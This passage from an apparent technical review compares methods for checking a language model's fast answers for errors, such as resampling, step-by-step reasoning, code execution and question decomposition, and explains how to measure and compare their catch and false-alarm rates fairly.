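Percentages and frequencies can lead to different calculations. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. With percentages, a model has to combine the three figures to find the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. With counts, among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are sick and 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy test positive, so the answer is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. Jhang compared the two versions, but most of the models made almost no errors on either. Only the figures in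 the question changed, and the models always answered with a percentage.

These experiments all measure accuracy, so they show that changing the form can make the second estimate better or worse, but not how often the second estimate would be wrong on the same questions as the fast answer. The five candidates in a weighted reply are also not five separate checks, because the model wrote them all in a single call and could see the earlier ones as it wrote each later one.

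### Running a program

Running a program changes the process more than any other form here, because the model no longer does the arithmetic. For 17 × 24, a one-line program would return 408 and reveal the error in the fast answer. But the model still has to write the right program. If it misreads a word problem and adds 17 and 24 instead of multiplying them, the program will return 41. If the fast answer came from the same misreading, the two answers will agree and the check will miss the error.

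In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew longer. Its remaining errors occurred when it ran no code or miscopied the result. A system can prevent both by always running the program and reading the output directly. This test also measured accuracy rather than error detection. But when a program is this much more reliable than the fast answer, the system can return the program's result and has little need to detect errors in the fast answer.

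## Checking by working the problem out step by step

A step-by-step check asks the model the original question again in a new conversation, without showing it the fast answer, and tells it to write out its reasoning before it answers. The system raises an alarm if the two final answers differ. For example, if the fast answer to 17 × 24 is 418 and the step-by-step working gives 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408, the system raises an alarm.

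The reasoning has to come before the answer. If a model writes 418 first and explains it afterwards, it produced the answer without using any steps, and 418 is already in the text when it writes the explanation.

### What the written steps change

A step-by-step check replaces the fast path's computation with a series of smaller ones, such as 17 × 4, whose results later passes can read from the text. This makes an error that comes from doing too much at once, such as a lost carry in the middle digit, less likely to recur. Resampling and paraphrase checks instead repeat the fast path's computation, the first with a new random draw and the second on a different input.

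Models trained to reason at length also correct themselves more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares such "thinking" models with ordinary ones from seven model families. The thinking models corrected themselves in about 21–55% of their responses, and the ordinary ones in 3–15%.

But both answers still come from the same weights, so they rely on the same knowledge and usually the same reading of the question. As with running a program, written working does not help if the model misreads the question the same way again. A new arithmetic slip can also lead to the same wrong answer. If the model writes 17 × 4 = 78, it gets 340 + 78 = 418, which matches the fast answer, so the check misses the error.

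*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that sources with impossible statistics swayed Qwen3-32B and each of three Claude models almost exactly as much as sources with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off. A step-by-step check that reads the same source as the fast answer would probably accept the same false claim.

### Keeping the fast answer out of the prompt

If we show the model 418 and ask it to reconsider, everything it then writes depends on a text that already contains 418, and it can easily produce an argument for that answer.

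Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether a model is less likely to change its answer when it can see it. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then got a second chance at each. The second prompt either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx", and sometimes included advice attributed to a fictitious second model. Averaged over the kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When it could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed it, so a check done that way would catch no errors.

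Some of the changes the model made when its first answer was hidden were random, because it ran at temperature 1, and nobody reported how many corrected an error. The model also gave its second answer without writing out its reasoning, so the experiment shows how seeing the first answer affects the second, but not how it affects written reasoning. Explicitly asking a model for a verdict on its answer can work better than leaving it free to change the answer, as happened when Gemma 3 27B reviewed its own trivia answers.

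A model still favours its fast answer when that answer is hidden from it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measured how strongly a model favoured an answer by the spread of its probabilities before any reasoning. When Mistral-7B had a strong favourite on a set of common-sense questions, it tended to write shorter reasoning, explain that answer more and give fewer reasons against the alternatives. A fast answer with a high probability can therefore bias the check even when it is hidden. Resampling is also most likely to repeat such answers.

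### How often reasoning exposes a fast error

Both rates of a check can be calculated from how often both processes, only one, or neither is right on the same questions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports these figures for models that judged other models' responses, once with thinking and once without. For ordinary chat, both verdicts were right in 93.4% of cases and both were wrong in 2.1%. Only the verdict with thinking was right in 2.7%, and only the verdict without thinking was right in 1.8%.

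If each verdict is a choice between two responses, two wrong verdicts always match. Thinking would then catch 56% of the errors in the fast verdicts and raise a false alarm on 1.9% of the right ones, and 59% of all its alarms would be true. The check is much more useful where reasoning adds accuracy. On responses to reasoning problems, only the thinking verdict was right in 16.6% of cases and only the fast verdict in 1.7%, so about nine alarms in ten would be true.

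In *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) have a reasoning model solve each mathematics problem twice, once normally and once with a prompt that makes it skip its thinking phase. If the answers differ, the model receives both answers and thinks again.

They also report an "error rate" for pairs of answers, which is probably the share of problems on which the two answers agree and are both wrong. A check would miss these errors. The rate is far too low to be the share of wrong final answers, since it is 1.25% on AIME24, where the same model's reasoned answers were wrong more than half the time. If the rate does count shared errors, the figures for R1-7B, a small distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, give the following rates.

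| | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without thinking that are wrong | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| One answer with thinking and one without agree on a wrong answer | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Two answers with thinking agree on a wrong answer | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Catch rate of thinking as a check on answers without it | 71% | 86% |
| Highest possible false-alarm rate | 9% | 12% |

The last row is a maximum because Wu and colleagues do not report how often both answers were wrong but different. Thinking answers were wrong on about 12% of the problems in each set. At least a third of those errors on GSM8K, and three in ten on MATH500, were on problems that the other mode also got wrong, so they could not cause false alarms.

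With the thinking phase skipped, the model still writes out a solution before its answer, so this is not strictly a fast path. Many similar comparisons have the same problem. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text and found that, with thinking switched off, they often deliberated and corrected themselves in the visible answer instead. An answer given without written working would probably be wrong more often, and its errors might overlap less with those of the check.

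### Breaking a question into smaller ones

Sometimes the system can set the steps in advance. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with answers to a sequence of sub-questions, and flagged the direct answer when the two disagreed. One question was what year work began on the world's second longest road tunnel. Asked directly, GPT-5.1 answered 2002. When it had to name the tunnel first and then give the year, it correctly answered 1992.

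The experiment covered nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1,433 questions from six question sets. Every question required several facts, and the models could not look anything up. Each question had a plan that broke it into sub-questions, and people verified every plan. In one version of the check, the model received the whole plan and answered all the steps in a single call. In the other, it answered one sub-question per call, with earlier answers filled in. Gemini 2.5 Flash decided whether two final answers meant the same thing.

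The table shows how the single-call version performed on GPT-5.1's direct answers in four of the sets. It also shows resampling, which here used seven direct answers and raised an alarm only if no answer appeared four or more times. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published figures.

| | Bamboogle | FRAMES | Mintaka | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers that are wrong | 15% | 28% | 14% | 46% |
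| Catch rate, decomposition | 63% | 52% | 32% | 59% |
| Catch rate, resampling | 18% | 12% | 15% | 5% |
| Precision, decomposition | 86% | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Precision, resampling | 50% | 91% | 43% | 86% |
| False-alarm rate, decomposition | 2% | 10% | 2% | 16% |
| AUROC, decomposition | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The AUROC was 0.67 on CRAG and 0.79 on HotpotQA, the other two sets. Asking GPT-5.1 whether it was sure of its answer was cheaper and gave AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.74 over all six sets. This did better than decomposition on CRAG, where GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer with and without decomposition, and decomposition caught only 40% of the errors.

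GPT-5.1 used medium reasoning effort even for its "direct" answers, so these rates come from comparing two kinds of reasoning. The other models answered at temperature 0 and were told to return only a short answer.

With weaker models, a check can have high precision and still flag many right answers. On MuSiQue, the version with separate calls caught 82% of Llama-3.3-70B's errors with a precision of 86%, but it also flagged about 40% of the right answers. Because 75% of the model's direct answers were wrong, flagging every answer would have given a precision of 75%.

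Madhwal and colleagues' results only loosely support their claim that decomposition detects four to five times as many errors as resampling at similar precision. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models on the four sets in the table, average precision was almost the same, at 68% for single-call decomposition and 69% for resampling, but decomposition was less precise in eight of the twelve cases. Its average catch rate was about two and a half times as high. In individual cases, the ratio ranged from 1.4 to 12 and fell between four and five only twice. The gap was much larger for Llama-3.3-70B, where resampling caught 2–7% of the errors and decomposition with separate calls caught 77–91%.

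Much of the gap comes from the rule used for resampling. A majority rule does not flag a wrong answer that the model gives in five of seven samples. Madhwal and colleagues also tried every threshold on three of the sets and kept the one with the best balance of precision and catch rate, which required six or seven matching answers. The next table gives averages over those three sets, with resampling before the slash and decomposition after it.

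| Resampling / decomposition | Precision | Catch rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91% / 94% | 76% / 91% | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% / 94% | 85% / 89% | 0.75 / 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% / 90% | 55% / 88% | 0.65 / 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% / 71% | 68% / 55% | 0.76 / 0.73 |

With a suitable threshold, resampling caught nearly as many errors as decomposition on the two Qwen models and more on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Decomposition still had a large lead only on Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison slightly favours resampling if its thresholds were chosen on the same questions used to score it, because decomposition had no threshold to tune. Token use was similar, at 6.5 times that of a direct answer for resampling and 5.6 times for decomposition.

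The hand-verified plans help decomposition because they rule out a wrong reading of the question. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the plans, people judged 103 of 120 valid. A system that relied on such plans would sometimes answer a different question, which would add false alarms.

### Why the steps do not supply missing knowledge

Decomposition flagged many errors it could not correct. When GPT-5.1's two answers disagreed, both were wrong in 67% of cases, only the direct answer in 15%, and only the decomposed answer in 18%. This split is approximate, because the precision figures imply a somewhat larger share of false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro's disagreements split almost the same way. Replacing the flagged answers with the decomposed ones would therefore have introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

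The sub-questions give the model no new facts, but they can help it find and combine what it knows, as in the tunnel example. If it does not know when work on a tunnel began, asking about that tunnel separately just produces another guess. The two guesses often differ, which raises a true alarm. In the terms used earlier, such cases are joint errors without a collision.

Decomposition improved the weaker models' answers but not the strongest ones'. Qwen2.5-72B gained 27 percentage points on Bamboogle when it had the plan. For GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models, the change over all six datasets ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 5. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already carry out such steps internally, so their remaining errors come mostly from missing knowledge.

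### Whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning could make the check more or less likely to give the same wrong answer as the fast path. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied the related question of whether a model's wrong answers match each other more often when it reasons.

The study, published in September 2026, used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can run with thinking on or off. The weights, prompt and sampling settings stayed the same, so only the reasoning differed. Each model answered every problem in five question sets eight times in each mode. For a problem with *n* wrong samples, of which *n*ₐ give the wrong answer *a*, the *collision index* is

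C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

C is the chance that two wrong samples, drawn at random without replacement, give the same answer. If five of the eight samples are wrong, three giving 418 and two giving 398, then C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. The table shows the average C over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

| Collision index | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
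|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On the three sets with open answers, the model also gave 43–65% as many different answers with thinking as without it. The last two sets are multiple-choice, so the model had the same options in both modes, but with thinking it concentrated its errors on fewer of them.

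Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the averages in the two modes cover different problems. On MATH-500, 117 problems drew at least two wrong answers from the 8B model with thinking off, but only 25 did with thinking on. Those 25 could be problems with one tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such problems to use. The index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12.

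Many of these sets are small, and only four of the nine matched comparisons are statistically clear on their own. The evidence is mostly that the results consistently point in the same direction, and they come from two models of the same family. Comparisons with models from two other families mostly pointed the same way.

Reasoning also has an opposite effect on majority voting. The share of problems with fewer than half of the samples right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Althoubi treats these as the problems where a vote depends on how the wrong answers are spread, although they include some where every sample was wrong and no vote could help. Wrong answers were more concentrated, but this mattered on fewer problems, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

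The index compares reasoned answers with each other and, separately, answers without thinking with each other, so none of this measures how often a reasoned answer repeats a fast error. Even without thinking, the models wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem. Whether concentrated errors help or hurt a step-by-step check depends on where they concentrate, as an invented example shows.

| Share of wrong answers | Fast path | Check A | Check B |
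|---|---|---|---|
| 418 | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 398 | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| 428 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that two wrong answers from this process match | 38% | 66% | 66% |
| Chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong fast answer | 38% | 45% | 31% |

The two checks concentrate their errors equally, but only Check A has the same most common error as the fast path. Check A would therefore give the same wrong answer as the fast path more often than a resample would, and Check B would do so less often.

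If the above reading of Wu and colleagues' figures is right, R1-7B behaves more like Check B. Two answers with thinking agreed on a wrong answer more often than one with thinking and one without, even though the answers without thinking were wrong more often. This result comes from one small model on mathematics, but it suggests that an answer with thinking is a better check on an answer without thinking than on another answer with thinking.

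### Where reasoning lowers accuracy

A step-by-step check raises a false alarm whenever the model's fast answer is right but its reasoning leads to a wrong one. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) sorted the errors that models made only in thinking mode into five kinds, none of which dominated: reading too much into the question, applying a rule where it does not hold, making a mistake while carrying out sound reasoning, inventing facts, and failing to settle on an answer.

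Published accuracies are enough to put a floor under the false-alarm rate. With *b* and *e* for the error rates of the fast path and the check, as before, the joint errors cannot exceed *b*, so

f ≥ (e − b) / (1 − b)

For example, if the fast path gets 80 of 100 questions right and the check gets 70, the check must be wrong on at least 10 of the 80 that the fast path got right. The table applies this calculation to cases where reasoning reduced accuracy.

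| Model and task | Accuracy without reasoning or steps | Accuracy with them | Lowest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning problems | 29.1% | 12.8% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, is an object in the picture? | 87.4% | 71.0% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bamboogle with a plan | 83.7% | 75.6% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions about images | 55.9% | 52.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, breeds of cats and dogs | 79.3% | 76.2% | 4% |

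The actual rates are higher unless the two processes fail on exactly the same questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the precision and catch rate that Madhwal and colleagues report imply a rate of about 16%, compared with the minimum of 10%.

The first row comes from *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), where thinking cut a small model's accuracy by more than half and used about five times as many tokens. A probe of the model's internal states detected errors equally well with and without thinking, so those states still contained information about errors that the final answers did not reflect.

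The second row depends partly on whether a missing answer counts as a disagreement. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) gave 1,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs to two versions of a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text), one with thinking and one without. The thinking version didn't commit to an answer on 22% of the questions and was right on 91.1% of the rest. A system that counts missing answers as disagreements would raise many false alarms here, while one that ignores them would leave more than a fifth of its fast answers unchecked. The system needs a rule for missing answers, such as running the check again.

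The last two rows come from *The Cost of Reasoning*, in which Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) prompted one vision-language model to reason on four sets of questions. Accuracy fell on questions that mainly required recognizing something or recalling a fact, but rose from 63.6% to 70.4% on mathematics with pictures and from 38.1% to 46.0% on expert-level problems. When a model has to identify a dog's breed, for example, describing the dog adds little to what the model can already extract from the picture, and a mistake about the ears can lead to the wrong breed. A step-by-step check therefore suits questions with several steps better than recognition questions.

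### Confidence in a reasoned answer

Step-by-step reasoning makes a model's confidence in its answer less informative, so acting on a disagreement only when that confidence is high is a less reliable way to filter out false alarms. The model has usually stated a conclusion by the end of its working, so the probability of the answer's tokens mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the text above it. After writing 340 + 78, for example, a model can give 418 a very high probability even if one of those two numbers is wrong.

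Welch and colleagues found that reasoning raised these probabilities for right and wrong answers alike. They scored how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one. Prompting the model to reason reduced the score from 0.71 to 0.23 on cat and dog breeds and from 0.43 to 0.22 on mathematics with pictures.

To find the cause, they took 3,900 questions on which the model's final answer also appeared in its reasoning, and blanked out every mention of the answer in the reasoning. They then recomputed the probability of the same final answer. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, almost the 0.50 that the model reached without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Much of the added confidence therefore came from the model having already written down its answer.

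The effect depends on the model. In Singal's test, the entropy of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong "yes" answers with an AUROC of 0.90 in the version without thinking and 0.49 in the version with thinking. GLM-4.1V, a thinking model from another developer, still reached 0.72. In both thinking models, entropy over the reasoning separated right from wrong answers better than entropy over the answer.

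Agreement between several reasoned answers holds up better than token probability, but the evidence conflicts on whether reasoning improves it. Welch and colleagues drew ten samples per question and found that reasoning raised the score for agreement from 0.35 to 0.68 on mathematics with pictures. The score fell only on cat and dog breeds. Althoubi found the opposite for the two Qwen3 models, where agreement detected errors slightly better with thinking off (AUROCs of 0.87–0.96) than with it on (0.81–0.94). The results may differ because Welch and colleagues' model answered directly when it didn't reason, so its samples had no working that could vary, while Althoubi's models still wrote long solutions with thinking off.

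## Comparing the four checks on the same questions

The catch rates and false-alarm rates in the earlier sections come from different models, questions and kinds of answer, so they don't show which check is best. A fair comparison would run all four checks on the same fast answers from the same model. No published study appears to have done this.

### A fair test, in order

The model first answers each question once on the fast path, at temperature 0, and the team stores the answers. If the stored answer to 17 × 24 is 418, every check judges 418. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses this arrangement for resampling and withholds the stored answer unless at least half of the samples support it.

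Unless every check scores the same answers, a comparison can confuse the quality of the checks with the quality of the answers. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 ways to estimate how much to trust an answer. Some of these methods prompt the model to state its confidence along with its answer, which also changed the answers. With four such prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, ranged from 83% to 92%, so the resulting AUROCs were calculated on different sets of errors.

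Next, the team should label each stored answer right or wrong before running any checks, so that an alarm cannot influence how it labels borderline answers.

The team then runs each check on all the stored answers, including the right ones, which are needed to measure the false-alarm rate. As with the step-by-step check, the prompt should leave out the fast answer unless the check is meant to judge it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models received correct working for a problem with a wrong answer in the final sentence. Mistral-7B gave that wrong answer 98% of the time, and the larger Qwen3-14B 48% of the time. The team records every call and its input and output tokens, including the calls used to write and filter rewordings.

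The team sets the alarm thresholds on separate questions, because a threshold chosen on the test questions will look better than it is. Wang and Zhang reserved 50 questions for tuning and tested on 500 others. Fifty would be too few for setting an alarm threshold, because at their average accuracy of about 70%, only about 35 answers would be right, and a false-alarm rate of 10% would depend on three or four of them.

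Finally, the team compares catch rates at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose a step-by-step check catches 70% of errors and flags 12% of right answers, while resampling catches 75% and flags 25%. These figures don't show which check is better. The team has to lower the agreement threshold until resampling also flags 12% of right answers, then compare the catch rates. With five samples, agreement can take only six values, so there may be no threshold that flags exactly 12%. In that case, the team can interpolate between the catch rates at the thresholds on either side.

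### How certain a difference is

Running two checks on the same errors makes their difference easier to measure. In this invented example, the fast path gave 200 wrong answers.

| Wrong fast answers | B raises an alarm | B raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A raises an alarm | 90 | 30 |
| A raises no alarm | 10 | 70 |

On the same 200 errors, Check A catches 60% and Check B catches 50%. Both checks catch or both miss 160 of the errors. Of the other 40, Check A alone catches 30 and Check B alone catches 10. If the checks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference is about 4 to 16 points. If the team had tested each check on a separate set of 200 errors, the interval would be about 0 to 20 points.

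A *bootstrap* gives a 95% confidence interval for any rate. A program draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the set contains. It recalculates the rates, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The program has to draw whole questions, each with all its samples and rewordings, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.53, as in the earlier example of a mathematics verifier, 5,000 samples, ten for each of 500 questions, would provide only as much information as about 870 independent observations.

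### More questions or more samples

A team with a fixed number of calls has to choose between testing more questions and drawing more samples for each. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, studied this choice for a related quantity, which is how often a model's answer to a yes-or-no question differs from its own most common answer. With *m* questions and *n* samples of each, the expected squared error of the estimate is at most

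1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

The first term comes from the choice of questions, and the last from random variation between samples. The middle term is a bias that more questions cannot remove. For example, if a model answers yes half the time, the true rate of disagreement with its most common answer is 50%. With two samples, the estimate is 0% when they agree and 50% when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 25%.

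For a budget of *B* calls, the bound is lowest when

m = √(πB/8) and n = √(8B/π)

With 10,000 calls, that means about 63 questions with about 160 samples each. Quadrupling the budget doubles both numbers.

This split does not apply to measuring a catch rate. The bias arises because the estimate relies on the same few samples to identify the most common answer. To measure a catch rate, the team fixes the check in advance, for example at five samples and a majority rule, and counts how many wrong fast answers it flags. Running that check twice on one question reduces the error from random sampling. Running it once on each of two questions reduces that error equally well, and also reduces the error from the choice of questions. It is therefore better to use the calls on more questions, as long as labelling them takes little work.

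A measured catch rate is more precise when the test includes more wrong fast answers. For a catch rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 errors and 7 with 200. If the fast path gets 5% of questions wrong, finding 200 errors takes about 4,000 questions. To save calls, the team could run the checks on all 200 wrong answers but only on a random sample of the right ones. This would leave the catch rate unchanged and only make the false-alarm rate less precise.

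### Measuring overlap

A catch rate describes only one check. To measure how much two checks duplicate each other, the team needs three more counts of the wrong fast answers: how many each check repeats (its collisions with the fast path), how many both miss, and how many only one catches.

In the example above, the two checks miss 70 of the same errors. If their misses were independent, they would have only about 40 in common (40% × 50% × 200). Check B catches half of the errors by itself, but adding it to Check A would catch only 10 more.

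With three or more checks, the team should count the errors that all of them miss, because estimating that number from the overlap between pairs can give too low a figure. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studied this problem for combinations of 67 models. All the models were wrong on 5.2% of questions, whereas a statistical model based on the correlations between models predicted 2.3%. A system that chooses one of its models' answers cannot be right on those questions, so they correspond to the errors that all four checks miss.

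A correlation can also mislead when the fast path and the check differ in accuracy. If the fast path gets 90% of questions right and the check gets 60%, the highest possible correlation between their results is 0.41. At that value, the check is never right when the fast path is wrong, although 0.41 looks like a moderate overlap. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, corrects for this by dividing the correlation φ by its maximum. With *p* for the accuracy of the more accurate process and *q* for that of the other,

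φ_max = √(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)))

The share of questions that only the less accurate process gets right is then

q(1 − p)(1 − φ/φ_max)

Ali tested this on pairs drawn from ten open-weight models and measured how much accuracy each pair gained by pooling its votes. The raw correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in these gains. The adjusted correlation explained 67% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both correlations are calculated only from whether answers are right, so neither counts collisions.

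### An audit of diversity scores

Developers often use diversity scores to decide which models to combine, and they might choose a check the same way. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examined five such scores using 30 models and questions from MMLU-Pro. Kim compared the accuracy of the majority vote with that of the best member for all 31,900 possible groups of two to four models. The vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups of three.

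The table shows how each score correlated with the gain from voting in groups of three, before and after Kim controlled for the members' best and average accuracy.

| Score | What it measures for a pair or group | Correlation with gain | After control for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | Questions that at least one model gets wrong | −0.65 | +0.34 |
| Disagreement | Questions that exactly one model gets right | −0.67 | +0.29 |
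| Jaccard overlap | Joint errors as a share of questions that at least one gets wrong | +0.54 | −0.23 |
| Focal diversity | How rarely other models fail when a given model fails | −0.54 | +0.05 |
| Double fault | Questions that both models get wrong | −0.45 | −0.43 |

Before controlling for accuracy, diversity appears to hurt and overlap appears to help, because these scores largely measure how weak the models are. Strict diversity had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the members' average error rate, and weak members can make the vote less accurate than the best member alone. Under a different control for accuracy, strict diversity's correlation with the gain dropped to +0.09, so the benefit it appears to have after the first control is not reliable either.

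Only double fault had a correlation that kept the same sign under every control. That correlation still ranged from about −0.18 to −0.57 across the main variations of the analysis, and it was weak on hard questions. Double fault also poorly predicted which groups would beat their best member on new questions, with an AUROC of 0.60.

Kim studied votes among different models that all reasoned before answering, not alarms on a fast path. But the problem with the scores is partly arithmetic, so it applies to checks as well. For any two processes,

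average error rate = double fault + ½ × disagreement

A check can therefore get a higher disagreement score just by being wrong more often. For example, the earlier check with mostly separate errors was wrong on 20% of questions. A worse check might be wrong on 40%, with the fast path also wrong on 14%, and the two might give the same wrong answer in half of those shared errors.

| | Better check | Worse check |
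|---|---|---|
| Disagreement score | 25.6% | 32% |
| Catch rate | 82% | 65% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 32.5% |

The check with the higher diversity score catches fewer errors and raises twice as many false alarms. A team should therefore choose a check by its catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, and use the overlap counts to decide whether another check would catch additional errors.

### Faults that spoil a comparison

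Sometimes a program cannot extract an answer from the model's text. If the test counts this as a disagreement, a check can appear to catch a wrong fast answer just because its reply was badly formatted. Dropping such questions makes the test easier. Kim began with 500 questions, but even after retries only 356 had a readable answer from all 30 models. Average accuracy was 66% on the dropped questions and 79% on the rest. Ali puts unreadable answers in a separate category and never counts them as correct. A test of checks could do the same and report both rates with and without the missing answers. A retry that asks for only a letter, as some of Kim's did, would turn a step-by-step check into another fast answer.

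A model that grades the fast answers may share their errors. Suppose 200 fast answers are wrong, but the grader marks 40 of them correct, and the answering model repeats those 40 errors in every sample. A step-by-step check catches 120 of the 200 errors, including 30 of those 40, while resampling catches 100, none of them among the 40. The true catch rates are 60% for the step-by-step check and 50% for resampling, but the measured rates would be 90 of 160 (56%) and 100 of 160 (63%), which reverses their order. Wang and Zhang gave their grader, GPT-5.1, the reference answer, which reduces this risk. Grading differs from deciding only whether two answers match, a task for which *Do I Really Know?* instructs the model to ignore whether either answer is true.

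Multiple-choice questions make a check that only guesses look useful, because picking one of four options at random flags 75% of wrong answers. It also flags 75% of right ones. If the fast path guesses on 200 such questions, about 50 answers will be right by luck, and flagging any of them counts as a false alarm even though the model did not know the answer. Free-answer questions avoid most of these problems.

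The test of the paraphrase check should use the same rewordings as the working system. If people remove rewordings that change the meaning before the test, but nobody removes them in the working system, the measured false-alarm rate will be too low.

The checks can also differ greatly in how much compute they use. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the large amount of compute needed for repeated runs as a drawback of resampling. But *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that written reasoning often runs to a few hundred tokens per question. A model that writes 300 tokens of reasoning could instead write 100 direct answers of three tokens each, although each separate call may have to read the question again. The team should therefore compare the checks using equal compute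 as well as in their usual form.

### What existing studies allow

Several studies compare two of the checks on the same questions. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compared resampling with paraphrase on six question sets, averaging over 16 models. They also tested their own method, which puts an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question and measures how much the answers change.

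| AUROC | Resampling | Rewording | Added sentence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

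Resampling did slightly better than rewording on all six sets, and Wu, Jiang and Aragam suggest that some rewordings changed the meaning. Adding a sentence, which leaves the question intact, did better than both. But it requires one set of answers with the sentence and another without it, so some of its advantage may come from the extra calls.

Wang and Zhang came closer to the test described above, with frozen answers, separate tuning questions and similar numbers of samples. Over twelve combinations of model and question set, the best resampling score had an average AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.776 for a score that used rewordings. Rewording did better for GPT-5-mini on trivia (0.79 against 0.72) and worse for Qwen3-4B on CoQA (0.70 against 0.77). The way of comparing answers made a larger difference, since the best resampling score tested whether the samples contradicted the answer,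 and one based on general similarity of meaning reached 0.765. All the models wrote out their reasoning first, so none of these errors came from a fast answer.

Shi and colleagues also compared a single reasoned answer with their majority votes over answers to repeated and reworded questions, but they measured only final accuracy. On GSM8K, the single answer was right 77.4% of the time, less often than either vote. Madhwal and colleagues measured error detection, but only for resampling and decomposition. None of these studies includes output abstraction, so the table below compares the four checks by how they work and the kind of evidence behind them.

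| | Resampling | Paraphrase check | Output abstraction | Step-by-step check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The random draw | The wording, and often the random draw | The form of the answer, and sometimes the computation | The computation |
| Errors it can reach | Answers that vary between samples | Errors that depend on the wording | Errors that change the coarse answer | Errors from doing too much in one pass |
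| Source of false alarms | Right answers that vary between samples | Changed meanings and harder wordings | Mistakes on the coarse question | Faulty reasoning where the fast answer was right |
| Cost beyond the fast answer | Several short calls | Writing and filtering rewordings, then a short call for each | Designing the question, then usually one short call | One long call |
| Strength of evidence | Strongest: many direct tests of error detection, some of them large | Moderate: direct tests, with mixed results against resampling | Weakest: mostly studies of accuracy and error patterns | Moderate: direct tests, but often against answers that already involved some reasoning |

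## Setting the alarm level and combining checks

A team that has measured its checks still has to decide which alarms to act on. The choice depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

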